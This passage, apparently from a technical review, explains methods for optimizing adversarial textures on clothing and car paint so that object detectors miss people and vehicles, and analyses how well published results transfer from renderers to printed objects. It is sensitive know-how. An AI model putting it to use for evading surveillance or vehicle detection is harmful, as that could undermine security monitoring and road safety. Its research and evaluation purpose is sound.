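c = Σ_i c_i · softmax((g_i + log p_i) / τ)

where c_i is one of the fixed colours and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how closely the blend resembles a single choice.

Suppose green, brown and black have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. With τ = 0.3, the value used in training, the pixel is 79% green and 21% brown, with almost no black. With τ = 0.1, it would be 98% green. The printed pixel is pure green, so training uses slightly different colours from those on the finished shirt. Blending the colours lets gradient descent move the control points, and the coloured patches move with them.

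### Warping the cloth

Hu and colleagues randomly distort the clothes in each training image instead of simulating fabric. This technique, called non-rigid mesh augmentation, extends EOT to average over shapes as well as views. The distortions are thin-plate splines, smooth warps that move a few control points to new positions and bend everything between them as little as possible.

One warp moves the vertices of the body and clothes in 3D. The other slides the texture over the surface, which is harder because of the seams. The front and back of the shirt are separate pieces on the sewing pattern, with blank space between them. Hu and colleagues call this layout "geometrically plausible" because distances within each piece match those on the garment. But sliding the texture sideways on this layout could put blank space, or part of a different piece, on the wearer's chest.

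They therefore make a second, "topologically plausible" layout, in which points that are neighbours on the garment are also neighbours on the map. A procedure called Zipping pulls the matching edges of the pieces together, while spring-like forces keep each triangle close to its original shape. The result distorts distances too much for printing, so the renderer uses both layouts for every pixel:

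1. Find point A, the place on the sewing pattern that the pixel would normally show.
2. Find the same point, B, on the zipped layout, using its barycentric coordinates.
3. Move B to a new position, C, with a thin-plate spline.
4. Find the triangle that contains C, and the barycentric coordinates of C within it.
5. Find the matching point, D, on the sewing pattern and use its colour.

Suppose A is on the front of the shirt, 1 centimetre from the side seam, and the warp shifts the pattern by about 3 centimetres. D is then on the back piece, about 2 centimetres past the seam. The pixel takes its colour from the texels around D, and its gradient goes to them too.

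PyTorch3D renders the warped clothes under a randomly chosen type of light, and the program pastes the person onto one of 376 background photographs. The program more often chooses camera angles from which the detector still confidently detects the person. The loss is the detector's confidence in the box that best overlaps the person.

### Tests on people wearing the clothes

Hu and colleagues optimized a separate texture for each detector. In simulation, the textures hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 99.4% of images, from YOLOv3 in 94.5% and from Deformable DETR in 88.8%. They counted an attack as successful only if no confident box overlapped the person with an IoU of at least 0.1. The usual threshold of 0.5 can exaggerate success, because a box around part of the person doesn't count as a detection. An earlier repeating texture from the same group succeeded in 99.98% of images at a threshold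 of 0.5 but in only 21.7% at 0.1.

Hu and colleagues also optimized textures with each warp alone, with both, and with neither, then tested them on increasingly distorted clothes. The texture optimized without warps became sharply less successful as the distortion increased. Moving the vertices helped somewhat, but sliding the pattern helped much more, even when the distortion went beyond the range used in training. Using both was slightly better than sliding alone.

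For the physical test, three actors wore printed T-shirts and trousers and turned slowly in front of a camera 3 metres away. Faster R-CNN missed them in 85.9% of frames with the full method, 19.3% with a texture optimized without warps, and 0% with random camouflage. Each figure comes from 192 frames from six videos, so the frames aren't independent, but the 67-point difference between the full method and the version without warps is too large to dismiss. Only the warps differ between those two, which makes the comparison unusually strong evidence about a renderer. The actors only turned on the spot, so the test covers hanging cloth better than vigorous movement.

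The pattern worked less well against detectors it had not been optimized for. The texture made for Faster R-CNN hid the simulated person from YOLOv3 in 28% of images. But it looked like ordinary clothing. In a survey of 93 people, it scored 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, close to the 5.05 for normal camouflage, while the older adversarial patterns scored between 1.69 and 2.54.

### Predicting poses the camera never recorded

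Small warps can't turn a standing person into one who is crouching or waving. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) fits a dynamic radiance field to video of a person. For each pixel, the field outputs a body part and a UV position instead of a colour, and the program looks up the colour in an editable texture. Because the field takes the body's pose as an input, it can predict where the clothing will appear in poses that are not in the video.

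The gradient only has to reach the texture, so the program doesn't need to backpropagate through the field. Li and colleagues also make the colour independent of viewing direction. This stops the optimizer from producing a different pattern for each camera, which ordinary Gaussian splatting allows, but it also means the rendered fabric can't have any sheen.

They sample poses from a distribution fitted to the person's video and a public collection of human poses. A diffusion model generates the pattern, which repeats over the clothes. The table gives success rates for 1,000 new poses against the R-CNN detector that supplied the gradients, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

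| Pattern | Poses used in optimization | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' camouflage | One | 28.5% |
| Diffusion model | One | 25.5% |
| Diffusion model | Poses from a video | 85.6% |
| Diffusion model | Sampled poses | 92.8% |

The last three rows are the most informative because they all use a diffusion model and differ mainly in the poses. The first row tests the 2023 method less directly because Li and colleagues adapted its pattern to their own body model. When they kept the person still in both optimization and testing, the two attacks performed almost equally.

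The new poses came from the same distribution as the training poses, and the same radiance field rendered both, so the test does not measure renderer error. The average success rate was 79% on five recorded movement sequences not used in training.

Li and colleagues also printed the pattern on long-sleeved tops and trousers. The detector missed the wearer in 80% to 84% of frames in videos from a hallway, a lawn and a library. A texture made for one person was 20% to 35% less successful on another, which the researchers attribute to differences in body shape and movement. In simulation, a pattern on the upper body alone succeeded in 23% of images, and adding the arms and thighs, which move the most, raised this to 84%.

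### Simulating the fabric

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) replace random warps with HOOD, a pretrained network that predicts how cloth moves. They dress a walking figure in a T-shirt, trousers and a rigid hat, and vary the fabric's softness, stiffness and density. Their loss covers the whole walking sequence and gives more weight to frames in which the detector is confident. A frame with a confidence of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with 0.1.

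The method backpropagates through both the renderer and the simulator, but a texture attack should only need gradients through the renderer, because repainting a shirt doesn't change how it falls. So a slower, more accurate simulator could compute the cloth's movements in advance, and the optimizer could reuse them at every step.

Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the person:

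| Version | Simulated video | Real clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Without the sequence loss | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% |

Cloth simulation made the largest difference, but the type of fabric hardly mattered. The success rate was 91.0% for denim, 90.1% for cotton and 92.2% for chiffon. Each older attack also varied by only about four points across fabrics, although Zhou and colleagues write that these attacks weaken substantially when the fabric changes. Plausible movement seems to matter more than matching the fabric's exact stiffness.

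Hu and colleagues' 2023 camouflage succeeded in only 41% of frames in Zhou and colleagues' simulated test. However, the test cameras pointed down from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, the range Zhou and colleagues had trained on, whereas Hu and colleagues had filmed from a height of 1.55 metres.

Attacks from 2026 use several kinds of renderer. *AdvSerial* (2026) wraps a UV map around a garment mesh, animates it with human motion and renders it in PyTorch3D. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds camouflage from small learnable tiles and optimizes it through Gaussian splatting, with an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) models clothes as an infrared camera would record them, and arranges patches of insulating aerogel to hide the wearer. That attack becomes much weaker when something covers much of the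 pattern, because the visible part differs too much from the simulated pattern.

### Folds, sheen and the comparison with cars

Thin-plate splines don't model gravity or collisions between layers of cloth. They are also smooth, so they reproduce sharp creases poorly. HOOD models bending and contact, but Zhou and colleagues used it only for a man of standard size walking forwards.

Another weakness is that PyTorch3D's standard shading leaves out cast shadows, so a pattern deep in a fold has more contrast in the rendered image than in a real photo.

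The two sides of a fold also reflect light onto each other, more than most parts of a car do. If each side passes 40% of its reflected light to the other, instead of the 20% in the car door and wing mirror example, changing one side's albedo from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the other's brightness from 0.52 to 0.73, more than twice the rise on the car. The assumption that each pixel depends only on its own texels is therefore less accurate for creased cloth.

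Sheen is usually a smaller problem. Cotton is nearly matt, but satin and some polyesters have highlights that move with every fold, and Zhou and colleagues printed their clothes on polyester. A renderer that gives each texel the same colour from every direction can't reproduce those highlights.

The difficulties are largely reversed for cars, because an attacker can get an accurate 3D model of the body but the lacquer reflects the sky and the street. In RAUCA's ablation, nearly all of the gain came from the network that added light and weather. For clothes, the largest measured gains came from modelling pose and cloth movement. Better shading might also help, but neither Zhou and colleagues' ablation nor the experiments by Hu, Li and their colleagues test it.

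## Varying views, weather and colour during optimization

The random warps in Hu and colleagues' clothing attack don't follow the physics of cloth, but they made the camouflage far more effective on real shirts. Random variation can also make up for other rendering errors. For example, a texture that fools the detector across a wide range of rendered brightnesses may also work at the real brightness, even if that is unknown.

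Roboticists call this technique domain randomization. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network that learned from simulated images to locate objects on a table. The images varied in surface textures, camera position, and the number, position and specular reflection of the lights. This variation removed the need to calibrate the real camera.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the underlying assumption formally. If φ stands for the parameters of a scene, and P is the distribution from which the program draws them, then the real scene has to satisfy

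P(φ_real) > 0

For the texture to work, the real scene must be one that the renderer could have drawn. But φ contains only what the renderer can vary, so if it can't draw fog, no choice of settings will produce a foggy street. RAUCA's extra weather images, for instance, helped only when a trained network reproduced the weather on the car. The texture can fail even in a scene that φ covers, because EOT minimizes the average loss and a rare scene barely affects the average.

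### Even changes and moving highlights

Suppose the bonnet and door of a car both carry a pattern with brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.2. A random brightness change of +0.25 turns these into 0.85 and 0.45 on both parts, so the contrast stays at 0.4. A metallic highlight that adds 0.8 to the bonnet turns both of its colours white but leaves the door unchanged, which no single brightness change can reproduce.

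When the camera moves, the highlight moves to another part of the car and hides the pattern there. A texture that depends mainly on the bonnet could work at every random brightness and still fail in sunlight. Suryanto and colleagues saw this kind of failure with the DAS and FCA textures on a car in Unreal Engine, where reflections hid most of the pattern.

Strong sun also weakens attacks optimized with more variation. Liang and colleagues tested several textures in CARLA and found that YOLOv3's AP under ACTIVE was 50.3% at noon and 32.2% at sunset. Under RAUCA it was 29.6% and 13.2%, and under their own attack 5.3% and 2.2%. AP for a car in normal paint differed little, at 92.3% at noon and 90.2% at sunset. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks at noon to overexposure. Randomizing light and gloss inside the renderer, as FPA does, at least includes some of these highlights in the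 optimization.

### ACTIVE's random changes

ACTIVE makes random changes at two points in each optimization step. Before the network adds light and shadow, the program shifts and rescales the repeating square so that the attack doesn't depend on one alignment with the bodywork. After pasting the car into the street, it applies random output augmentation, which changes the brightness by up to 0.25, multiplies the contrast by 0.75 to 1.5, scales the image to 25% to 100% of its size, and moves it sideways or up and down. According to the published algorithm, these changes apply to the finished picture, so the street gets brighter or darker along with the car.

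The shrinking may be important because all of ACTIVE's reference images show the car from 5 metres away and 15 degrees above, while the test cameras were 5 to 15 metres away and up to 45 degrees above. A car drawn at a quarter of its size looks roughly as it would from 20 metres, so the random sizes cover every distance in the test. Shrinking can also blend neighbouring pixels, which adds some of the blur that ACTIVE's network can't reproduce.

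However, random changes to a flat image can't reveal more of the vehicle's roof. Suryanto and colleagues report that ACTIVE's performance stayed fairly stable across distances, and that the camera's pitch affected the attacks more than its distance or compass direction did. The effect of pitch is consistent with this limitation, but it could also arise because a low camera sees more of the tyres, which the texture doesn't cover.

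In ACTIVE's ablation, output augmentation alone lowered YOLOv3's average AP slightly more than triplanar mapping alone did, and each lowered it more when the other was present. The mapping lowered AP by 13 points on its own and by 17 when added to the augmentation, probably because varying the brightness of a misplaced pattern doesn't correct its position.

Augmentation was the more useful of the two only with the four newer versions of the loss. With DTA's original loss, each gave an AP of 48% on its own. The experiment switched all the output changes on or off together, so it can't separate the effect of colour from that of size.

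### One view and many views

*ALLUDE* optimized one texture against the detector DETR with almost no variation, using a single raised, fixed camera at noon in clear weather. When the unchanged texture was tested from the same camera, DETR's AP was 0% in all nine kinds of weather. The result is most informative at noon and in light and medium fog, where a random pattern left AP at 100%.

The texture did much worse when the camera moved. The table shows DETR's AP at noon in clear weather:

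| Camera | Normal paint | Random pattern | Texture optimized for one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raised (used in optimization) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed, in front | 100% | 96% | 33% |
| Flying over | 89% | 64% | 78% |
| Close circle | 94% | 70% | 76% |
| Wide circle | 100% | 95% | 95% |

On the three moving paths, the optimized texture was no better than random noise. Leaving other views out of the optimization therefore weakened the texture far more than leaving out other weather, at least for this car and detector.

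Optimizing over a moving camera is the obvious remedy, but it is harder. In a second experiment, *ALLUDE* tested attacks on ten kinds of object, using the same camera path for optimization and testing. An attack counted as successful if AP fell below 50%. The success rate was 78% for the fixed, raised camera, 65% for the close circle, 45% for the wide circle and 20% for the flyover. The fixed camera in front of the object gave only 41%, so the number of views isn't the only factor.

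### Conflicting gradients

Optimizing one texture for many views is difficult partly because a colour change that helps in one view can hurt in another. When the program averages the gradients from a batch of views, opposing gradients partly cancel out. Gradients from similar views add up, so a batch with many views of a car's left door pushes the texture mostly towards what works in those views.

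Liang and colleagues' remedy is Loss-Prioritized Gradient Decorrelation, the second technique in their 2025 attack. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the loss and the texture gradient separately for each view in the batch.
2. Sort the views from the highest loss to the lowest, so that those where the attack is failing come first.
3. Keep the first gradient unchanged. From each later gradient, subtract any part that lies along the gradients already processed.
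4. Average the results and update the texture.

The third step is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, a standard way to make a set of vectors perpendicular to one another. If g_i is the gradient for view i, the adjusted gradient is

h_i = g_i − Σ_{j<i} [(g_i · h_j) / ‖h_j‖²] h_j

Suppose a texture has two texels. The front view has the higher loss and a gradient of (2, 0), and the side view has a gradient of (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5). Decorrelation changes the side view's gradient to (0, 1), which makes the average (1, 0.5). If the side view's gradient were (1, 1) instead, it would also become (0, 1), so the part it shares with the front view would count only once.

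The method removes conflicts, as Liang and colleagues say, but only from the adjusted gradients. In the example with opposing gradients, a small step along the plain average lowers the front view's loss at a rate of 1 and leaves the side view's loss unchanged. A small step along the decorrelated average lowers the front view's loss at a rate of 2 but raises the side view's at a rate of 0.5. The method therefore favours the hardest view in the batch, sometimes raising an easier view's loss. If the side view's loss rises enough, that view will come first in a later batch.

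Liu and colleagues raise a related objection in their 2026 paper, whose attack combines gradients from several detectors instead of several views. They argue that discarding the conflicting parts of the gradients loses information about what each detector responds to, and their method tries to realign those parts.

On its own, decorrelation lowered AP from 11.8% to 8.6% on YOLOv3 and from 41.0% to 31.6% on Faster R-CNN. Copying gradients to unsampled texels lowered AP more, but decorrelation added only 4.6% to the time for each step. The attack also became stronger as Liang and colleagues increased the batch from 1 view to 40. They take this as evidence for decorrelation, but larger batches should also help a plain average, and they don't report how it performs as the batch grows.

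*Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (2025), by several of the same researchers, gives the views different weights instead of making their gradients perpendicular. Updating the texture for one view at a time made the training loss oscillate. Accumulating gradients over several views and reweighting them made the loss fall more smoothly and end lower.

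### Sampling the hardest conditions

R-PGA, the attack based on relightable Gaussian splatting, changes which views the program renders, whereas decorrelation can only rearrange the views already in a batch.

Uniform sampling ignores that some scenes are harder than others, a problem that *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes in robot training. For cars, detectors are especially hard to fool when the camera is low. In Liang and colleagues' test, YOLOv3's AP under RAUCA averaged 13.2% over eight camera angles, but it was 38.7% with the camera level with the car and 0% from 60 degrees above. The average therefore overstates how well the attack works against a camera on another car, which is nearly level, though not against one on a drone.

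Lou and colleagues found that three earlier attacks failed from similar directions, even though their patterns were different. They attribute this to the car's shape and to the parts that the texture doesn't cover. Their method, Hard Physical Configuration Mining, divides the possible combinations of camera pitch, compass angle, distance and lighting into bins, and keeps a difficulty score for each bin. Every score starts at a high value, such as 10. When the program draws bin i and measures a loss L, it updates the score:

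s_i ← μ s_i + (1 − μ) L

The momentum μ is 0.5, so each new score is halfway between the old score and the latest loss. With a loss of 0.8, the first update lowers a score from 10 to 5.4. This averaging keeps one unusual result from dominating the score while the texture is still changing.

The program then draws bins with a softmax probability:

P(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature τ, which Lou and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the program's draws are weighted towards bins with high scores. At first, a bin the program has never drawn is about 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 5.4, so the program tries nearly all the bins before it concentrates on the difficult ones.

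### The link to the worst case

An attacker who wants a texture to work everywhere would ideally minimize the loss in the worst bin. Finding that bin exactly would mean searching through all of them at every step. Lou and colleagues argue that their sampling gets a similar result more cheaply, because it follows the gradient of the log-sum-exp function:

J = τ log Σ_i exp(L_i / τ)

This function is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. With M bins, it satisfies

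max L_i ≤ J ≤ max L_i + τ log M

The gradient of J is an average of the bins' gradients, weighted by the softmax of their current losses. If the program draws bins with those probabilities, its average update equals the gradient of J.

R-PGA samples using the stored scores, but Lou and colleagues' proof replaces them with the current losses. The claimed equality therefore holds only when the scores match the losses or all differ from them by the same amount. The match is only approximate, both because of momentum and because a score changes only when the program draws its bin. If there were as many bins as combinations in their CARLA test (4,320), with eight draws per step, each bin's score would be updated once every 540 steps on average, and the texture could change a lot between updates.

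The temperature casts more doubt on the worst-case argument. R-PGA's loss for one image is a detection confidence, which can't exceed 1. If the scores record that loss, then once their starting values have little effect, a bin where the attack always fails is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be sampled as one where it always succeeds. With 4,320 bins, τ log M is 8.4, so J can exceed the worst loss by much more than 1, the full range of possible losses. Minimizing J at this temperature is therefore closer to minimizing a slightly weighted average of the losses than to minimizing the worst one.

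A temperature of 0.1 would shrink the gap to 0.84 and could make the hardest bin about 22,000 times as likely as the easiest. But the program might then spend most of its time on views where no texture can fool the detector, for example because it can recognize a car from the tyres alone.

The sampling still lowered average AP by about 3 points in R-PGA's ablation. AP fell on all six detectors, though only from 3.4% to 3.3% on YOLOX. Lou and colleagues also plot the loss by camera direction, and R-PGA's is lower and flatter than that of earlier attacks. However, those attacks used different renderers as well as different sampling methods, and the ablation measures only average AP, so neither result shows how much the sampling strengthened the attack from its worst views.

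## How much of the attack survives outside the renderer

Sampling difficult views strengthens an attack where it is weakest, but the program still computes the loss from rendered images, which differ from those a real camera records. Depending on the attack, this difference can reduce the effect by a few points of AP or eliminate almost all of it. A renderer's average pixel error on test textures, the usual measure of its accuracy, is a poor predictor of how much of the effect will be lost.

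### Why average pixel error misleads

Suppose L_pred(T) is the loss that the program computes for a texture T, and L_true(T) is the loss on the image that the texture really produces. Then

L_pred(T) = L_true(T) + e(T)

where e(T) is the part of the loss that comes from renderer error. Gradient descent lowers the sum. It can do so by finding a texture that fools the detector, or by finding one for which the renderer errs in the attack's favour. The gradient is the same in both cases.

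Suppose a random search tests 1,000 textures that all have a true detection confidence of 0.60, and renderer error shifts each prediction by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The texture with the lowest prediction will typically have a predicted confidence of about 0.44, but on a real car it would still get 0.60. If the true confidences also varied around 0.60 with the same standard deviation, the winning texture would have a predicted confidence of about 0.37 and a true one of about 0.49, so only half of the predicted improvement would be real.

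Gradient descent is an effective search, so it can find textures that exploit large errors in the renderer as well as textures that are better attacks. Testing the renderer's accuracy on randomly chosen textures can miss these errors because it doesn't search for them. The networks in DTA and ACTIVE, for example, scored well on plain-coloured cars, which look nothing like optimized patterns.

Average error also doesn't show which pixels are wrong or in which direction. Suppose a car covers 98,304 colour values in an image, and raising any of them by one grey level changes the detector's confidence by 0.000005, up for some values and down for others. If the renderer gets every value wrong by two grey levels in random directions, their effects mostly cancel, and the confidence typically shifts by about 0.003. If every error lowers the confidence, it shifts by 0.98, even though the average pixel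 error is still two grey levels.

No real attack reaches the second extreme, because a detector doesn't respond so evenly over such a large change, and a texture with 12,288 colour values can't control the error at each pixel separately. But an optimized texture will usually be closer to that extreme than a random texture.

Averaging over many views makes a texture less dependent on renderer errors that differ from view to view, because exploiting any one of those errors then helps little. It doesn't help with errors that appear in every view, such as missing reflections.

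A better test is to take the finished texture, draw it with a different renderer, and compare the detector's results.

### Four textures in Unreal Engine

The ACTIVE paper (Suryanto et al.) tested four attacks on CARLA's Audi e-Tron in one simulated town, with YOLOv3 as the detector. It rendered each texture first with the attack's original renderer and then with Unreal Engine 4, which rendered the whole scene. With normal paint, the car's AP@0.5 in Unreal Engine was 99.57%.

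| Attack | Renderer used for the attack | AP in that renderer | AP in Unreal Engine | Share of the drop that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Neural Mesh Renderer | 88.55% | 96.09% | 32% |
| FCA | Neural Mesh Renderer | 52.05% | 92.28% | 15% |
| DTA | Flat projection and learned renderer | 16.91% | 41.95% | 70% |
| ACTIVE | Triplanar mapping and learned renderer | 1.28% | 7.29% | 94% |

The last column uses a starting AP of 99.57% for both renderers. FCA lowered AP by 47.52 points in its original renderer and by 7.29 points in Unreal Engine, which is 15% of the original drop.

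Suryanto and colleagues report a score for normal paint only in Unreal Engine, so the starting score for the original renderers is an assumption. If a normal car drawn by the Neural Mesh Renderer scored 95%, the share of the attack's effect that survives would rise from 32% to 54% for DAS, because its original drop was small. FCA's share would rise only from 15% to 17%, so the finding that it loses most of its effect doesn't depend on this assumption.

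Suryanto and colleagues attribute the failure of DAS and FCA to reflections, and ACTIVE's result to its accurate mapping. The test can't establish either explanation, because the attacks also differ in their loss functions and in how much of the car they cover. DAS paints only part of the body, which limits its effect in any renderer.

A stronger attack can also tolerate more renderer error. In these experiments, a detection counts only if its confidence is at least 0.30. If renderer error adds 0.15 to the confidence, a car that scored 0.05 rises to 0.20 and stays undetected, while a car that scored 0.25 rises to 0.40 and is detected. Part of ACTIVE's 94% may therefore come from a loss function that pushes scores lower, even if its renderer is no more accurate.

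The comparison between DTA and ACTIVE is the most informative. According to the paper's supplement, Suryanto and colleagues re-optimized DTA with ACTIVE's learned renderer, although the comparison lists DTA's original network. If the supplement is right, both textures were optimized with the same model of light and shadow, so the difference between 70% and 94% must come from the mapping, the loss, the random image changes or the larger texture.

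The test also favoured DTA and ACTIVE, the two attacks with learned renderers, because their networks had trained on images from CARLA, which runs on Unreal Engine 4. Suryanto and colleagues, who developed both attacks, optimized new DTA and ACTIVE textures for the test but used the published DAS and FCA textures unchanged.

FCA also did badly in an Unreal Engine test with more camera positions, where its optimized texture hid the car less well than a pattern of random colours. YOLOv3's AP was 90.7% for normal paint, 76.9% for FCA, 70.0% for the random pattern and 60.3% for a simple, unoptimized camouflage pattern.

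*ALLUDE*, from an independent group, found something similar. It put the published FCA texture on the same type of car in Unreal Engine 5.7 and tested it on the detector DETR. From a fixed, raised camera at noon in clear weather, AP was 100%, the same as for normal paint. AP fell to 6% in light fog and 0% in medium fog, while a random pattern left it at 100% in both. The texture could therefore still fool a detector when fog softened the light, which fits the idea that sunlight and reflections hide it. However, the test used only one camera position and a detector that FCA had not attacked.

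*ALLUDE*'s own texture still worked at noon from that camera, although it was optimized with gradients from Mitsuba 3. A texture can therefore remain very effective after a change of renderer, at least when the detector and viewpoint stay the same.

### The builders' own model cars

Suryanto and colleagues also tested both of their attacks on one-tenth-scale 3D-printed models of a Tesla Model 3. For DTA, they photographed a normal and a camouflaged model at ten indoor and outdoor locations, every 45 degrees around the car. For ACTIVE, they took 240 photographs of each model at five locations, from three distances and two height ranges.

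| Attack and detector | CARLA, normal paint | CARLA, attack | Model car, normal paint | Model car, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA, EfficientDet-D0 | 98% | 34% | 94% | 34% |
| DTA, YOLOv4 | 99% | 76% | 96% | 61% |
| ACTIVE, YOLOv3 | 86% | 23% | 91% | 9% |
| ACTIVE, YOLOv7 | 93% | 42% | 95% | 49% |

ACTIVE also lowered AP on the model car from 81% to 26% for MobileNetV2, from 96% to 26% for EfficientDet-D2, and from 96% to 40% for YOLOX-L.

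The simulated and real-world results aren't directly comparable, although the attacks appear to lose almost nothing between the two, and two of the four results are better on the model car. For DTA, the model car had a texture made for EfficientDet-D0, while the CARLA result for YOLOv4 comes from a texture made for YOLOv4. A texture made for another detector shouldn't do better against YOLOv4 than one made for it, so the model car was probably easier to hide than the simulated one. For ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues chose the texture with the lowest YOLOv3 score for the model car.

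The model may have been easier to hide if its printed body was less glossy than the metallic paint in Unreal Engine, because fewer highlights would cover the pattern. The CARLA tests also used different locations, distances and camera heights, which may have contributed.

Neither experiment included a model with a random pattern, so the drops don't reveal how much the optimization contributed.

### Six attacks on one model car

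R-PGA's physical test is more useful for comparing methods. Lou and colleagues printed several attacks' textures as stickers, put them on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5, and took about 1,200 photographs for each attack. They photographed the car from all sides in normal, strong and low light, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres (about 5 to 12 metres at full scale).

Six attacks appear in both this test and the paper's CARLA test. GCAC is Liang and colleagues' attack that copies gradients to unsampled texels, and GRAC is the related attack that reweights the gradients from different views. RAUCA-E2E is the version of RAUCA that optimizes the UV map directly. The table gives AP@0.5 for YOLOv3, the detector that supplied the gradients:

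| Texture | CARLA | Model car, average | Normal light | Strong light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 53% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| DTA | 35% | 83% | 80% | 79% | 91% |
| ACTIVE | 19% | 33% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| GRAC | 15% | 63% | 45% | 61% | 82% |
| GCAC | 12% | 56% | 23% | 64% | 82% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11% | 35% | 22% | 36% | 45% |
| R-PGA | 2% | 28% | 18% | 30% | 36% |

R-PGA is the strongest attack in both tests, and DTA is the weakest. To compare the two full rankings, take the difference d between each attack's two ranks. Three attacks move by one place, and ACTIVE moves by three, from fifth in CARLA to second on the model. The squared differences add up to 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is

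1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 0.66

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship. With only six attacks, two random rankings would agree at least this well about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that CARLA predicts the order of attacks on a real object. However, without ACTIVE, the other five attacks come in the same order in both tests.

CARLA was much worse at predicting each attack's strength. The detector's AP on normal paint was only 53% in CARLA, probably because that test included darkness, fog and views from directly overhead, so relative drops are a better comparison. ACTIVE removed 63% of the detector's AP in CARLA and 64% on the model car. R-PGA removed 96% in CARLA but 69% on the model car, and GCAC's reduction fell from 77% to 38%.

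Lighting accounts for most of GCAC's decline. In normal light, GCAC worked about as well as ACTIVE and RAUCA-E2E, but in low light the detector's AP rose to 82%. Badly placed stickers or poorly printed colours should have weakened the attack in normal light too.

The three attacks that held up best, ACTIVE, RAUCA-E2E and R-PGA, all varied the light or brightness during optimization. GRAC did badly in low light even though Lou and colleagues describe it as modelling light interactions. Varying the lighting may therefore matter more than modelling it accurately. Adding random brightness changes to GRAC and repeating the test would check this.

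On the model car, R-PGA's lead over its nearest rival, ACTIVE, was 4.4 points. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 6.1 points because they name RAUCA-E2E as the closest rival, but RAUCA-E2E scored 34.5% and ACTIVE 32.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on model cars, RAUCA beat ACTIVE. The two attacks are close enough that the choice of model, stickers and lighting could decide which does better.

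Results for the same attack also vary a lot between laboratories. Suryanto and colleagues measured an AP of 9% for YOLOv3 under ACTIVE, while Lou and colleagues measured 33%. A low AP on one model car is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on another, let alone on a full-size car.

### Printing, cameras and detectors

A weaker result on a real object isn't necessarily the renderer's fault. The printer may change the colours, the stickers may be in the wrong place, the camera may blur the pattern, and the test may use a different detector. One way to separate these causes is to measure the same texture four times with the same detector:

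1. Draw it with the attack's own renderer.
2. Draw it in the simulator.
3. Measure the colours of a printed sample, put those colours into the texture, and draw it in the simulator again.
4. Photograph the printed object in a scene that matches the simulated one.

Suppose the AP values are 5%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The attack's renderer then accounts for 10 points of the loss and the printed colours for 5. The remaining 20 come from the simulator's light and materials, the placement of the stickers and the camera. Photographing a car in normal paint would show whether the real scene is harder or easier for the detector in general.

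The published tests of DTA, ACTIVE and R-PGA skip the third step, so they do not estimate the printing error. Wiyatno and Xu came closest by using a colour chart to measure how the screen, the room and the camera changed each colour, though they combined all three effects into one correction.

Some attacks discourage unprintable colours with a non-printability score, a loss term that keeps each texel close to a colour on a list that a printer can reproduce. ACTIVE uses the same formula but replaces the printer's list with the most common colours in the background. This makes the car blend in, and dull greys and greens are usually printable, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the chosen colours will be.

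Cameras have trouble with fine detail, which is one reason for ACTIVE's smoothness penalty. When Suryanto and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their Unreal Engine tests, the attack tended to become more effective, but they didn't test whether smoothness helps with a real camera.

R-PGA's CARLA tests show how much the choice of detector matters, because the textures and the simulator stayed the same. R-PGA cut YOLOv3's AP from 53% to 2%. On two newer and more robust detectors, Lou and colleagues found much smaller drops, from 90% to 74% for DINO and from 94% to 67% for GLIP, which learned to match objects with written descriptions. Renderer error can't explain that difference, since a more realistic car would have looked the same to all three. (The same comparison lists YOLOv3 figures for several rival attacks that contradict the paper's main results, so it isn't a reliable ranking of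 attacks on DINO and GLIP.)

A test also needs images in which the detector finds the object before any attack. *ALLUDE* sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimizer, and discarded 14 because the detector missed the object without an attack. Counting those as successes would have made the attacks look stronger.

Full-size tests, such as the one with BEVCA's printed texture on a real Audi, avoid the problem of scale, but their results still combine errors from the renderer, the printer and the camera.

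### An attack with no 3D model

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from March 2026, fine-tunes ControlNet, an add-on that guides an image generator, to repaint the vehicle in a photograph, without using mesh renderers or simulated streets. One version copies the style of the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and the other uses something typical of the scene, such as grass in the countryside or water on a lake.

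The network first learns to apply the style while keeping the vehicle's original pattern of light and dark. A second training stage uses another set of loss terms to lower the detector's confidence and keep the colours close to those from the first stage. After training, the network can repaint a new photograph in about eight seconds without a separate optimization.

On street-level and other everyday photographs, the edits lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 85.6% to between 15% and 17%. After the first stage alone, AP was between 65% and 67%, so most of the effect came from the adversarial training. Smoothing filters, which remove some fine detail as a blurry camera would, weakened the attack only moderately. For the version that copies the surroundings, AP rose from 15.0% to 21.4% with one filter and to 29.8% with another.

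These figures aren't comparable with those for a painted car, because the network can repaint each photograph differently, whereas a real car has the same paint from every angle. The edited image also may not match any possible paint, since the network can change the apparent shading along with the colour. The method still has renderer error despite having no 3D model, because the image generator replaces the renderer. That error is the difference between the edited photograph and a photograph of a car really painted that way.

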